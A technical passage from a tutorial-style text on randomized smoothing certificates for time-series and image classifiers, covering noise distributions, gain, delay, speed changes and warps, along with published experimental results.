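Independent noise of standard deviation s on T samples has a norm close to s√T. The radius of 0.64 therefore covers random jitter up to about the per-sample limits given earlier, s = 0.057 for 128 samples and 0.005 for 16,000. (Timing jitter is a different problem, which belongs with time warps.)

The statement about s holds only with some probability. At s = 0.057, the norm of the jitter is below 0.64 in about half of the draws, and s has to fall to 0.047 for the norm to stay below 0.64 in 99.9% of them. The norm varies less relative to its size in longer series, so with 16,000 samples the two values of s differ by under 2%.

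The certificate covers every change with a norm below 0.64, random or not, including an error of 0.6 in one sample and the most damaging pattern that an attacker could compute from the network's weights. Random jitter is usually less damaging than an attack of the same norm because its component along any one direction has a standard deviation of s. If the base classifier's decision boundary is flat, jitter with s = 0.21 would change the smoothed prediction about once in a thousand draws, even though its norm is nearly four times the certified radius.

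However, the vote share alone doesn't guarantee this. A base classifier that reacts to the total power of the noise could have the same p_A of 0.9, yet its smoothed version would fail in more than half of the draws at s = 0.21. Relying on the milder figure therefore requires testing the classifier directly with random jitter.

### Measured radii on time series

Dong and colleagues measured such l_2 radii on six datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled time series. They trained three kinds of network at each noise level and certified with 1,000 noisy copies. The table gives the average certified radius for InceptionTime, a convolutional network, with accuracy in brackets.

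| Dataset | Length | Classes | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntheticControl | 60 | 6 | 0.247 (99.7%) | 0.902 (99.7%) | 1.182 (98.7%) |
| CBF | 128 | 3 | 0.248 (99.9%) | 0.979 (100%) | 2.051 (93.1%) |
| ChlorineConcentration | 166 | 3 | 0.144 (82.1%) | 0.243 (59.5%) | 3.228 (54.8%) |
| CricketX | 300 | 12 | 0.230 (82.3%) | 0.814 (83.1%) | 2.078 (78.5%) |
| CricketY | 300 | 12 | 0.226 (82.6%) | 0.776 (83.6%) | 1.562 (77.4%) |
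| CricketZ | 300 | 12 | 0.237 (83.1%) | 0.825 (83.1%) | 1.983 (79.2%) |

At σ = 0.1, the average radii for CBF and SyntheticControl are about 2.5σ, which is roughly the largest radius that 1,000 unanimous votes can certify, so more noisy copies would have given larger radii. If a series has unit variance, its norm is √T, and R/√T is both the largest relative gain error and the largest level of random jitter that the radius covers. For CricketX, even heavy noise of σ = 1.6 covers a gain error of only 12%, much less than the 64% in the log-gain example.

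The largest radii in the study come from its least accurate classifiers. On ChlorineConcentration at σ = 1.6, one variant reached an average radius of 3.752, or 2.35σ, with an accuracy of 54.5%. Its votes must have been nearly unanimous even though it was wrong almost half the time. All twelve combinations of network and method had accuracies between 53.7% and 55.1% at this noise level. Networks that return the same class for almost every series would produce this pattern. The average radius can't include errors as zeros, because at this accuracy it would then be below about 2.2.

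The study proposes a self-ensemble to increase vote shares. It trains one network on noisy series, each with a random mask that sets 10% of the samples to zero. For certification, it fixes five such masks, averages the network's outputs over them for each noisy copy, and takes the vote. The masks stay the same for all inputs, so the averaged network is an ordinary base classifier and the usual certificate applies. Averaging should make the winning class's lead over the others vary less from copy to copy. An ensemble of five separately trained networks has a similar effect but takes five times as long to train.

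The gains from masking vary by dataset. On ChlorineConcentration at σ = 0.4, masking contiguous stretches raised InceptionTime's average radius from 0.243 to 0.540 with no loss of accuracy. On SyntheticControl at σ = 1.6, the same masking cut accuracy from 98.7% to 65.7%, and masking scattered samples cut it to 45.0%. Masking also tended to lower the recurrent network's accuracy, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the sensitivity of sequential models to missing values.

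They also attacked the classifiers directly at σ = 0.4. On ChlorineConcentration, attacks of l_2 norm 0.25 succeeded against 98% of series without smoothing, 55% with plain smoothing and 24% with scattered masks. On CricketX, attacks of l_2 norm 1 succeeded against 67%, 32% and 33% respectively, so the masks did not improve on plain smoothing there.

### Gain and noise together

A microphone's signal can be both too loud and noisy. If amplitude is irrelevant, normalising the input and then applying ordinary smoothing handles both. Suppose the defender scales every input to norm 8 and certifies the sine with a radius of 0.64. The certificate then covers every gain, combined with any additive error of up to 8% of the amplified sine's norm. Such an error rotates the series by at most about 0.08 radians, so it moves the normalised sine by at most about 0.64.

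If amplitude matters, the defender has to apply both a random gain and random noise, and the order makes a large difference. Let x′ be the attacked input, e^κ the defender's random gain and ε the defender's noise, with standard deviation τ on each sample.

| Defender's operation | What the base classifier receives if x′ = e^a x | What it receives if x′ = x + δ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, then gain: e^κ(x′ + ε) | e^(κ+a)(x + e^(−a)ε) | e^κ(x + δ + ε) |
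| Gain, then noise: e^κx′ + ε | e^(κ+a)x + ε | e^κx + e^κδ + ε |

With the noise first, additive errors combine exactly, but an attack on the gain changes the level of the noise relative to the signal. Li and colleagues use this order for contrast and brightness in images, with one random brightness offset b shared by all pixels. For an attack with log gain k they first convert p_A into a lower bound p̃_A for offset noise of standard deviation e^(−k)τ. The certified region is then

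√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃_A).

With σ = 0.3 and p_A = 0.95, this condition certifies gains from 0.73 to 1.54 when b = 0. This range is narrower than the 0.61 to 1.64 certified with gain smoothing alone, because the worst-case base classifier could respond to the changed spread of the offsets.

Independent noise on every sample makes this effect far worse. The norm of a long noise vector is nearly constant, so a base classifier could detect even a slight change in its level. For small attacks on the gain, the certified range is approximately

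|a| · √(1/σ² + 2T) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

For the same σ and p_A, this allows a gain change of about 10% with 128 samples and 0.9% with 16,000.

Applying the gain first avoids the problem. An attack on the gain then leaves the noise unchanged, and the certified gains run from 0.61 to 1.64 again at any length. The price is that the random gain also multiplies the attacker's additive error. (Rounding in the speech experiment is an error of this kind, added between the two gains.)

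A safe joint region follows from a cap on the random gain. With σ = 0.3, the gain exceeds 1.57 in 6.7% of the draws. Treat those votes as lost. In the remaining draws, the base classifier sees the error δ enlarged by a factor of at most 1.57, and for p_A = 0.95 the prediction holds if

√((a/0.3)² + (1.57 · ‖δ‖₂/τ)²) < 1.47.

With τ = 0.5, this region includes a gain of 1.2 combined with any additive error of norm up to 0.42. Ordinary smoothing with the same noise and vote share would certify additive errors of norm up to 0.82, but for the sine, this covers a gain change of only about 10%.

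### Compositions by numerical calculation

Deriving such regions by hand becomes laborious when several transformations follow one another. General Lipschitz, the slope-based method of Korzh and colleagues, works for any composition that is resolvable and has a smooth enough smoothing distribution. It bounds the slope of the vote share from samples:

1. Draw many random parameters. For each, compute the score, which is the rate at which the logarithm of the probability density changes as the attack grows in a chosen direction.
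2. Sort the scores from largest to smallest. A base classifier whose vote share h rises as fast as possible votes for the class on the top fraction h of this list. The sum of these scores, divided by the number of draws, bounds the rate.
3. Repeat this on a grid of attack parameters β, and bound all the rates by a product p(h) · g(β), in which one factor depends only on the vote share and the other only on the attack.
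4. Integrate 1/p(h) to obtain a function ξ(h), and integrate g along the path from no change to the full attack to obtain ĝ(β).

The classes other than A start with a combined share of at most 1 − p_A, and A keeps its majority as long as this share stays below one half. The certificate therefore holds if ĝ(β) < ξ(1/2) − ξ(1 − p_A). For one additive parameter with Gaussian noise, ξ(h) = σ · Φ⁻¹(h), and the condition reduces to the usual radius.

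The functions ξ and ĝ don't have to be recomputed for each new input. For contrast and brightness together, building them took 170 seconds, and certifying 500 ImageNet pictures with 1,000 copies each took 1,350 seconds, compared with 1,675 for the method of Li and colleagues. For brightness and translation, certification took 2,905 seconds, compared with 1,500 for their method.

The evidence comes from images. The table shows the certified accuracy on ImageNet for the whole stated range of each change.

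| Composition | Korzh and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast 0.6–1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Brightness ±0.2, translation ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% |
| Contrast 0.8–1.2, translation ±25 pixels | 9% | – |
| Contrast 0.8–1.2, brightness ±0.2, translation ±15 pixels | 6% | – |
| Contrast 0.95–1.05, brightness ±0.1, translation ±3 pixels, blur 1–3 | 20% | – |

On contrast with brightness, the pair closest to gain with an offset, the new method and *GSmooth* both reached 62%. The new method's clearest gain was on brightness with translation. Contrast with translation reached only 9%, and Korzh and colleagues explain that the correct class often got less than half of the votes. Contrast and translation each worked well with brightness, so the results for pairs are hard to predict from the individual transformations.

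The 99.9% confidence applies to the estimate of the vote share. The functions ξ and ĝ have a separate numerical error, which shrinks with more draws and a finer grid. If the defender adds per-sample noise before the gain, the scores for the gain have a standard deviation of √(1/σ² + 2T), so even with more computation the certified range would shrink with the length of the series, as it does in the hand calculation.

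## Choosing the smoothing distribution and its width

Most of the certificates so far use Gaussian noise in the transformation parameter, but the general theorem allows any smoothing distribution with a density. The choice of distribution determines the formula that converts p_A into a radius. It also changes p_A itself, because the base classifier receives different random copies of the input.

### Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise

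When the transformation has one additive parameter and the noise is symmetric about zero, an attack α > 0 shifts the whole distribution right by α. For Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, the ratio of the new density to the old one never falls as the parameter grows, so the worst-case classifier assigns class A to every value up to some point q. A share p_A of the original draws falls in this region, so q is the p_A quantile of the noise. After the attack, half of the draws lie below α, so class A keeps its majority as long as α < q. The same argument holds in mirror image for negative attacks. With p_B = 1 − p_A, the certified radius is the p_A quantile of the noise.

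The table gives the formulas for standard deviation σ and the radii for σ = 1. The density of Laplace noise falls exponentially on both sides of zero.

| Noise | Certified radius | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | √3 · σ · (2p_A − 1) | 0.35 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Gaussian | σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Laplace | (σ/√2) · ln(1/(2 − 2p_A)) | 0.16 | 1.14 | 2.77 | 4.39 |

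The ranking reverses because the quantile is near the centre of the distribution when p_A is low and in the tail when p_A is high. For σ = 1, the densities at the centre are 0.29 for uniform noise, 0.40 for Gaussian noise and 0.71 for Laplace noise. Where the density is lower, the quantile has to be further out to cover the same probability, so uniform noise gives the largest radius up to a p_A of about 0.93. In the tail, the Laplace density falls most slowly, while the uniform density is zero beyond 1.73σ, so Laplace noise gives the largest radius above a p_A of about 0.95. Gaussian noise gives the largest radius between those values. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the largest possible radii are 1.73σ for uniform noise, 3.81σ for Gaussian noise and 6.28σ for Laplace noise.

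This comparison holds p_A fixed, as Li and colleagues do when they plot the radii of several distributions with equal variance. A real base classifier won't give the same p_A under each of them. Suppose it recognises a signal for every change up to 3σ and fails beyond that. Laplace noise exceeds 3σ more often than Gaussian noise does, so p_A is 98.6% under Laplace noise and 99.7% under Gaussian noise. Ignoring sampling error, the radii are 2.51σ for Laplace noise and 2.78σ for Gaussian noise. The Laplace distribution's heavy tail lengthens the radius at a given p_A but also lowers p_A, and for this classifier the second effect is larger.

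### Parameters that cannot be negative

Some transformations cannot be undone by another of the same kind. One example is the Gaussian low-pass filter, the signal version of Gaussian blur, which replaces each sample with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve of variance v. The variances of successive filters add, but no later filter can reverse an earlier one, so v is never negative. With v = 36, the filter halves the amplitude of a sine wave with 32 samples per cycle and practically erases one with 8.

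The smoothing distribution must then lie on the positive side. Exponential noise with mean m gives an especially simple proof. After an attack α, no draw falls below α, and above α the density is e^(α/m) times what it was. In the worst case all the votes against A lie above α, so their share grows from 1 − p_A to (1 − p_A) · e^(α/m). It stays below one half as long as

α < m · ln(1/(2 − 2p_A)).

This is again a quantile, but measured from the median of the noise instead of from zero. The same rule applies to the folded Gaussian (the absolute value of a Gaussian draw) and to uniform noise on an interval starting at zero. The next table compares the three distributions at a standard deviation of 10, for an attacker who can filter with any v up to 36.

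| Noise | Average v drawn | p_A needed to certify v ≤ 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10.0 | 98.6% |
| Folded Gaussian | 13.2 | 99.6% |
| Uniform from 0 to 34.6 | 17.3 | impossible |

Exponential noise needs the smallest vote share here. It also blurs the input least on average, which should make that share easier to reach.

Li and colleagues' experiments on blurred images support this. They smoothed with each of these distributions at equal variance, using a standard deviation of 10 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet and 5 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Exponential noise gave the largest average certified radius on all three datasets. With it, they certified 90.6% of the MNIST images and 51.6% of the ImageNet images for v up to 36, and 63.6% of the CIFAR-10 images for v up to 16. Under random blurring of the same strength, ordinary networks correctly classified only 12.2% of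 the images on MNIST, 8.4% on ImageNet and 3.4% on CIFAR-10.

In their slides, Li and colleagues go further and say that exponential noise usually performs best for transformations with few parameters. That advice should be limited to parameters that change in only one direction. For a parameter that can move both ways, exponential noise with standard deviation 1 and p_A = 0.9 certifies changes of up to 1.61 upwards but only 0.59 downwards. The certified interval is therefore 2.20 long, compared with 2.56 for Gaussian noise.

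### Parameters that multiply

Successive gains multiply, and the certificates for amplitude scaling took logarithms to make them add. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, drew the parameter directly from a distribution on the positive numbers. Their test case was gamma correction, which raises every pixel value between 0 and 1 to a power γ and looks like a change of brightness. Two corrections in a row multiply their exponents, and γ = 1 leaves the image as it is. Exponential noise would be a poor fit, because its density is highest at 0 instead of near 1, so they chose the Rayleigh distribution, which rises from zero to a single peak and then falls. With its median set to 1, the probability of a draw below z is 1 − 2^(−z²), and the certified range is

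√(log₂(1/p_A)) < γ < √(log₂(1/(1 − p_A))).

For p_A = 0.9 this runs from 0.39 to 1.82, and for p_A = 0.99 from 0.12 to 2.58.

The two ends of the certified range are the lower and upper quantiles of the noise, each divided by its median, so the quantile rule still applies on a logarithmic scale. Rayleigh smoothing is equivalent to smoothing over log γ with a distribution that has a standard deviation of 0.64 and a longer tail towards small values. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation in log γ would certify 0.44 to 2.27 at p_A = 0.9, so the Rayleigh range extends lower but not as high.

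Muravev and Petiushko compared the two, along with uniform and Laplace noise in log γ, on 500 CIFAR-10 images with 100,000 votes each. Rayleigh noise did best for small values of γ, but they claim only that none of the other distributions consistently beats it. These results assume that the corrected image is not rounded. Storing it with 8 bits per colour produced errors too large to ignore, and certified accuracy fell sharply when they added a second layer of noise to the pixels, as Fischer and colleagues had done for speech.

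With p_A = 0.95, Rayleigh noise certifies gains from 0.27 to 2.08, so the signal can become about 3.7 times weaker but only 2.08 times stronger. This lopsided range is useful when a signal is more likely to weaken than strengthen, for example when something covers a microphone. Clipping often limits the range for louder signals anyway.

The drawback of the Rayleigh distribution is its fixed width. Changing the scale parameter multiplies every draw by the same constant, which moves the centre but leaves the standard deviation of the draws' logarithm at 0.64. Muravev and Petiushko leave finding a family with adjustable variance to future research. A simple way to get one is to raise each draw to a fixed power. With the power ½, the certified range for p_A = 0.9 shrinks to 0.62–1.35, and the draws stay closer to 1.

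Later results suggest that the shape of the noise matters less than these differences imply. For contrast changes between 0.6 and 1.4 on ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues used Gaussian noise in the logarithm and certified 68% of images, the same figure they report for Muravev and Petiushko's method. For gamma correction between 1 and 2, they certified 66%, compared with 54% for that method, but they list Rayleigh noise for this test too, so the gain must come from something other than the noise family.

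### How wide the noise should be

For any of these families, doubling the width doubles the radius at a given p_A (on the logarithmic scale for multiplicative parameters). But wider noise also produces more extreme copies of the input, and the base classifier misclassifies more of them.

Suppose a base classifier returns the correct class A when a signal is delayed by at most 20 samples in either direction, and class B otherwise. The table shows what would be certified using 100,000 random delays drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

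| σ (samples) | Expected share of votes for A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | A, radius 7.6 |
| 4 | 100% | A, radius 15.2 |
| 6 | 99.9% | A, radius 18.2 |
| 10 | 95.4% | A, radius 16.7 |
| 20 | 68.3% | A, radius 9.2 |
| 40 | 38.3% | B, radius 11.4 |

When the noise is narrow, the vote is unanimous and the number of samples limits the certified radius. As the noise widens, the base classifier makes errors, which limit the radius instead. The radius changes little between these extremes, so the exact width isn't critical. At σ = 40, however, the smoothed classifier certifies the wrong class, even though the base classifier classifies the unchanged signal correctly.

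Li and colleagues found a similar rise and fall on ImageNet. For each transformation, the table gives the certified accuracy over the stated range at three widths, with accuracy on unchanged images in brackets. The width is the mean of the exponential noise for blur and the standard deviation of the noise for the other transformations.

| Transformation | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
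| Blur, v ≤ 36 (widths 5, 10, 20) | 0.0% (63.4%) | 51.6% (59.2%) | 48.4% (53.2%) |
| Translation by up to 100 pixels (20, 30, 40) | 0.0% (70.0%) | 50.0% (72.6%) | 55.4% (70.0%) |
| Brightness ±40% (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) | 70.2% (73.2%) | 70.0% (72.2%) | 67.6% (69.4%) |
| Contrast ±40% (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) | 58.4% (72.8%) | 63.6% (71.4%) | 65.0% (68.6%) |

The result for translation is zero because even 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 20 certify only 76 pixels. The zero for blur has a different cause, since the same number of unanimous votes with mean 5 would certify v up to 44. Certifying v = 36 allows fewer than 20 of the 100,000 votes to go against A. About 75 of the draws blur the image more than v = 36, and the network saw such heavy blur only rarely in training. Errors on 20 of those draws are enough to lose the certificate.

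A developer can start from measurements when choosing a width for a real device. Suppose every microphone in a batch is within 3 dB of its nominal gain. Certifying changes of 3 dB requires σ = 3/Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is 1.8 dB if the top class can get 95% of the votes and 3 dB if it can get only 84%. The same calculation works for speed. A motor that may run up to 5% fast needs a σ of about 0.03 in the logarithm of the speed factor at p_A = 0.95, and a clock with an error of at most 0.01% needs a σ about 500 times smaller.

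These measurements determine the range to certify, which is different from σ. That range may need to be wider than the tolerance on the data sheet. If one microphone is 3 dB too quiet and another is 3 dB too loud, their recordings of the same sound differ by 6 dB, so a certificate computed on the first recording must allow for a 6 dB change to cover the second.

The developer can then try several widths on validation data and keep the one that certifies the most inputs for the required range. Picking the width on the test set would inflate the reported certified accuracy.

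### Training for the vote

Developers usually train the classifier on randomly transformed copies of the inputs, drawn from the smoothing distribution, which raises p_A. This training can start from an existing network. Korzh and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them for two more passes through the data, which took 3 to 18 hours on one GPU.

Training on randomly transformed inputs accounts for most of the robustness that users see. Muravev and Petiushko changed the gamma correction parameter γ in small steps until each classifier made a mistake. The smoothed classifier tolerated about as large a change as the same kind of network trained on random gamma corrections but used without smoothing. In that test, smoothing provided a proof of robustness and increased the running time, but left the actual robustness almost unchanged.

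Average accuracy on random copies isn't quite the right training target, however, because two networks that are both right on 90% of all random copies can certify different numbers of inputs. If the first is right on 90% of the copies of every input, its radius is always 1.28σ. If the second is right on every copy of nine inputs out of ten and wrong on every copy of the tenth, it certifies 90% of inputs up to 3.81σ with 100,000 samples. At a required radius of 2σ, the second network therefore certifies 90% of inputs and the first certifies none.

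Consistency regularization, which Jeong and Shin introduced in 2020, pushes a network towards the second pattern. During training, the network processes several randomly perturbed copies of the same input, and an extra loss term grows when the network's predictions for them disagree. Li and colleagues, Muravev and Petiushko, and Korzh and colleagues all trained with it, so their comparisons do not isolate its effect.

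One result fits the all-or-nothing pattern. When Li and colleagues widened the certified range of brightness changes from ±40% to ±50% for the same ImageNet classifier, certified accuracy fell only from 70.4% to 70.0%. If the noise had σ = 0.4, as in their main experiment, certifying these ranges requires vote shares of 84% and 89%, and hardly any images had vote shares between the two.

Agreement between copies helps only if the copies belong to the same class. If they don't, the extra term penalises the network for correctly distinguishing them.

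### Different widths for different parameters

When a signal can change in several ways at once, each parameter needs its own width, if only because decibels and samples are different units. With independent Gaussian noise, the certified region is an ellipsoid. To cover a gain change of up to 3 dB together with a delay of up to 10 samples, the ellipsoid must include the case where both changes are at their maximum. With σ = 3 dB for the gain and σ = 10 samples for the delay, this requires a p_A of 92%, whereas either change alone requires 84%.

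If delays hardly change the network's output, the developer can double the width of the delay noise while losing few votes, and the required p_A falls to 87%. Wider noise therefore suits the parameters to which the network is least sensitive, and the measured ranges are only a starting point for choosing the widths.

The family of distributions matters more for two parameters than for one. The table gives the largest change the certificate allows in each of two parameters at once, for standard deviation 1 and p_A = 0.9. With exponential noise, the certificate covers only increases.

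| Noise | One parameter alone | Both at once | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.28 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Uniform | 1.39 | 0.78 | 56% |
| Exponential | 1.61 | 0.80 | 50% |

Uniform noise did better than Gaussian noise with one parameter but does worse with two. Its worst-case loss of votes grows almost in proportion to the sum of the parameter changes, and the condition for exponential noise involves exactly that sum. The condition for Gaussian noise involves the sum of the squared changes instead. Rayleigh noise also has a theorem for several parameters, but Muravev and Petiushko have to find its certified region numerically.

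### Why the width must not follow the input

Some signals tolerate more noise than others. A steady hum sounds the same after a long delay, whereas a click near the end of the recording may disappear. Trying several widths on each test input and keeping the one with the largest radius can produce a false certificate.

Suppose, for example, that the developer of the classifier with a limit of 20 samples tries σ = 6 and σ = 40 for each input. On the original signal, σ = 6 gives class A with a radius of 18.2 and σ = 40 gives class B with a radius of 11.4. The procedure returns A because its radius is larger, and certifies delays of up to 18.2 samples. If an attacker then delays the signal by 15 samples, σ = 6 still gives class A, but with a radius of only about 5. With σ = 40, class B wins 64% of the votes and has a radius of about 14. The procedure therefore returns B, although the delay is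 within the certified range.

The certificate for each width holds, and the classifier with σ = 6 returns A before and after the attack, as guaranteed. But the proof compares the votes of one classifier on two inputs, so it does not cover the procedure, which used one classifier for the original signal and another for the delayed one.

The simplest fix is to use one width for every input. A more flexible fix is to compute the width only from properties that the attack cannot change. A gain change leaves the shape x/‖x‖₂ unchanged, so a width computed only from the shape also stays the same, and the ordinary certificate holds. For circular delays, the width can be computed only from the magnitudes of the signal's Fourier coefficients, which these delays don't change.

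If the attack can alter the width, the proof has to compare the original noise with noise that is both shifted and stretched. For one Gaussian parameter, this reduces the certified radius only slightly. Suppose the rule only picks widths between 6 and 12 samples, so that no attack can more than double or halve σ. At p_A = 0.9, the worst-case radius is 1.12σ, where σ is the width chosen for the original input, compared with 1.28σ for a fixed width. The pair of 6 and 40 fails because the ratio is too large. At this vote share, increasing σ by a factor of more than 2.4 could overturn the majority even without any delay.

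Ordinary smoothing with jitter allows much less variation in the width, because a base classifier could detect even a slight change in the noise level of a long series. At p_A = 0.9, the width may vary by only about 8% for a series of 128 samples and 0.7% for one of 16,000, even before the attacker perturbs the signal. Choosing the width for each input is therefore far more practical for noise in a few parameters than for noise on every sample.

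A system can also store each certified input and its certified range, and return the stored class whenever a later input falls within that range. This restores consistency, but predictions then depend on the order in which inputs arrive, and the system has to work out whether a new recording is a transformed copy of an old one.

Trying several widths also weakens the statistical guarantee. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of relying on an overestimate of p_A. If the developer tries ten widths and reports the largest radius, the chance that at least one of the ten certificates relies on an overestimate can reach 1%. Running each test at a level of 0.01% brings this limit back to 0.1% but makes the radii slightly smaller.

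## Time shifts, speed changes and general warps

Changes to the time axis range from a delay, which has one parameter, to a general warp, which may need one parameter per sample. The certificate requires the family of transformations to be resolvable. On a continuous signal without ends, delays and speed changes meet this requirement, but most other families of warps do not.

### Delays

Successive delays add, so Gaussian noise in the delay gives the usual radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), in samples or milliseconds. Whole-sample delays are the simplest to apply to a stored recording because they need no interpolation. The developer can draw each random delay from a Gaussian and round it to a whole number of samples, as Li and colleagues do when they translate images. The delays still add exactly if the attacker's delay is also a whole number of samples.

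If the samples wrap around, a series of 128 samples has only 128 delayed versions, and the developer can run the base classifier on all of them. Weighting each prediction by the probability of its delay gives the exact vote. Shifting the weights by the attacker's delay gives the exact vote after the attack, so the calculation needs neither a confidence bound nor a worst-case argument. For the earlier classifier that recognises a signal delayed by at most 20 samples, the sampled certificate with σ = 10 covered delays of up to 16.7 samples, while the exact calculation shows that the smoothed prediction holds for delays of up to 20.

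If all 128 delays get equal weight, circular delays don't change the vote, so the classifier is invariant to them. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) combines invariance with ordinary smoothing. If a classifier is invariant to a group of transformations (a set that contains the inverse of each member and the result of applying any two in turn), a certificate that covers some inputs also covers all transformed versions of them. Circular delays form a group, and ordinary smoothing preserves the invariance because delaying independent noise does not change its distribution.

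With the ordinary radius of 0.64, such a classifier would keep its prediction for the running sine after any whole-sample delay and a further change with l_2 norm up to 0.64. Delaying this sine by 0.41 samples changes it by 0.64, so the certificate covers a delay of 5.4 samples but not one of 5.5.

### Speed changes

Successive speed factors multiply, so their logarithms add. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 in the logarithm u and p_A = 0.95, the certified radius is 0.1 × 1.645 = 0.164, which covers speed factors from e^(−0.164) ≈ 0.85 to e^0.164 ≈ 1.18.

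This range includes the 10% speed-up that moved the running sine by about 10 in l_2 norm. A vote share of 83% would be enough to certify that change alone. The random copies also stay recognisable, because 95% of them play at between 0.82 and 1.22 times the original speed.

Playing a signal 10% faster also raises its pitch by about 1.65 semitones. The certificate does not cover a person talking 10% faster or software that shortens a recording while preserving pitch, because neither raises the pitch in this way.

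Every speed change leaves one moment of the signal fixed. In x(e^u · t) this anchor is t = 0, and smoothing over speed alone certifies only speed changes with that anchor. Speeding up the sine by 10% around sample 64 gives x(1.1 · t − 6.4), which combines a speed change anchored at zero with a delay of 6.4 samples. A useful certificate for speed should therefore also cover some delay.

### Speed and delay together

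Let the transformation with parameters (u, s) turn x(t) into x(e^u · t − s), which delays the signal by s and then changes its speed. If the attacker uses (u₁, s₁) and the defender (u₂, s₂), the base classifier receives

x(e^(u₁+u₂) · t − (s₁ + e^(u₁) · s₂)).

Applying two of these transformations in sequence gives another from the same family, so the transformation is resolvable. It is not additive, because the attacker's speed change rescales the defender's delay. The order also matters, since delaying a signal by 10 samples and then doubling its speed leaves a delay of 5 samples, while doubling the speed first leaves the full 10.

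The combined parameters have the same form as those for gain and offset, so the two-step bound of Li and colleagues carries over. Let the noise have standard deviation σ in the log speed and τ in the delay. After the attack, the random delays have standard deviation e^(u₁)τ. The first step allows for this change of spread by lowering the vote share. For a speed-up, the worst base classifier votes for class A only when the random delay is short, and wider noise produces short delays less often, which gives

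p̃_A = 2Φ(e^(−u₁) · Φ⁻¹((1 + p_A)/2)) − 1.

The second step treats the rest of the attack as a shift of Gaussian noise and certifies it if

√((u₁/σ)² + (s₁/(e^(u₁)τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃_A).

A more precise method applies the Neyman–Pearson argument once, directly to the distributions of (u, s) before and after the attack. The table compares the two methods for σ = 0.1, τ = 8 samples and p_A = 0.95. The delays can go in either direction.

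| Speed factor | Largest certified delay, two steps | Largest certified delay, one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.6 samples | 10.1 samples |
| 1.00 | 13.2 samples | 13.2 samples |
| 1.10 | 9.5 samples | 10.7 samples |
| 1.15 | none | 6.9 samples |

The values in the last column are within a tenth of a sample of those given by the ellipsoid formula for additive parameters. The dependence on order therefore causes almost no loss here, and the visible loss comes from bounding in two steps. A single random delay gives very little information about the spread of the distribution it was drawn from, unlike noise on every sample.

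If the developer puts t = 0 in the middle of a 128-sample window, a 10% change of speed anchored anywhere in the window involves a delay of at most 6.4 samples. The joint certificate covers all these changes.

A general theorem can certify much less than this calculation. *GSmooth* gives a certified radius for any resolvable transformation, but the radius is divided by a constant M*, the largest effect that any attack can have on the combined parameters, relative to the noise, over all random draws. For speed and delay, M* is infinite under Gaussian noise because the effect of a speed attack grows with the random delay, which has no upper limit. The theorem then certifies nothing unless the developer restricts the delay noise to a bounded range. The slope-based method of Korzh and colleagues avoids this problem by averaging over the draws. It also certifies attacks along a path instead of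 fitting a ball around the original parameters, which suits a lopsided region like the one in the table.

### The ends of a recording

Real recordings are finite, so changing the time axis can push signal out of the window or require signal from outside it. Slowing a 128-sample recording by 10% from its start leaves only the first 115 samples' worth of signal in the window, and speeding it up again cannot restore the rest. Speeding up the original by 10% requires signal up to about sample 141, which was never recorded. Filling the gap with zeros or mirrored samples produces a series that no single speed change of the original would give.

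A developer who controls the recording can avoid most of this by storing more signal than the classifier uses. If the device keeps an extra 24 samples on each side and the random delay has σ = 8, 0.27% of the draws go beyond the margin. Counting those draws as votes against the winning class lowers the certified delay at p_A = 0.95 from 13.2 to 13.0 samples. Fischer and colleagues prove a similar correction for any base classifier that behaves as assumed with a probability slightly below one. Speed noise requires wider margins. With σ = 0.1, a draw three standard deviations above the mean plays the signal 35% faster and so uses 35% more of it.

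Margins help when the change happens before recording. If the trigger is late, the device records a later piece of the same continuing signal, with its own margins. But if someone delays a stored file and discards its end, margins can't replace the lost data.

### General warps

If the attacker warps the time axis by τ₁ and the defender by τ₂, the base classifier receives x(τ₁(τ₂(t))), which is again a warped version of x. However, the certificate requires a smoothing distribution over a few parameters, and the parametric families in common use are not closed under composition, so two warps from a family can combine into one outside it.

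One example warp plays the first half of a 128-sample window at 1.25 times the normal speed and the second half at 0.75 times. It has one knot, at sample 64. Applying it twice plays the signal at 1.56 times the normal speed up to sample 51.2, at 0.94 times up to sample 64, and at 0.56 times after that. The result has two knots, so no warp with one knot can reproduce it. Each further application can add more knots. The proof fails at the same step as for interpolated shifts, because no parameter γ_α(β) describes the combined change.

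Some curved warps form families that are closed under composition. One such family replaces t with t^γ, where time runs from 0 to 1. Applying two of these warps in a row multiplies their exponents, as with gamma correction of brightness, and both ends of the recording stay in place, so none of it is cut off. With σ = 0.1 in log γ and p_A = 0.95, the certificate covers exponents from 0.85 to 1.18. At either limit, the warp shifts parts of a 128-sample signal by up to about 7.8 samples. However, the developer has to fix the shape of the warp in advance, and the certificate covers only different amounts of that shape.

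For other warps, it helps to measure how far they are from adding up. Write the attacker's warp as t + v(t) and the defender's as t + u(t), where v and u are displacement fields that specify how far each moment moves. The base classifier then receives

x(t + u(t) + v(t + u(t))).

Treating the displacements as additive replaces the last term with v(t), which gives a timing error of v(t + u(t)) − v(t). If v changes by at most L per sample, this error is at most L · |u(t)|. The error is zero when the attack is a pure delay, because v is then constant.

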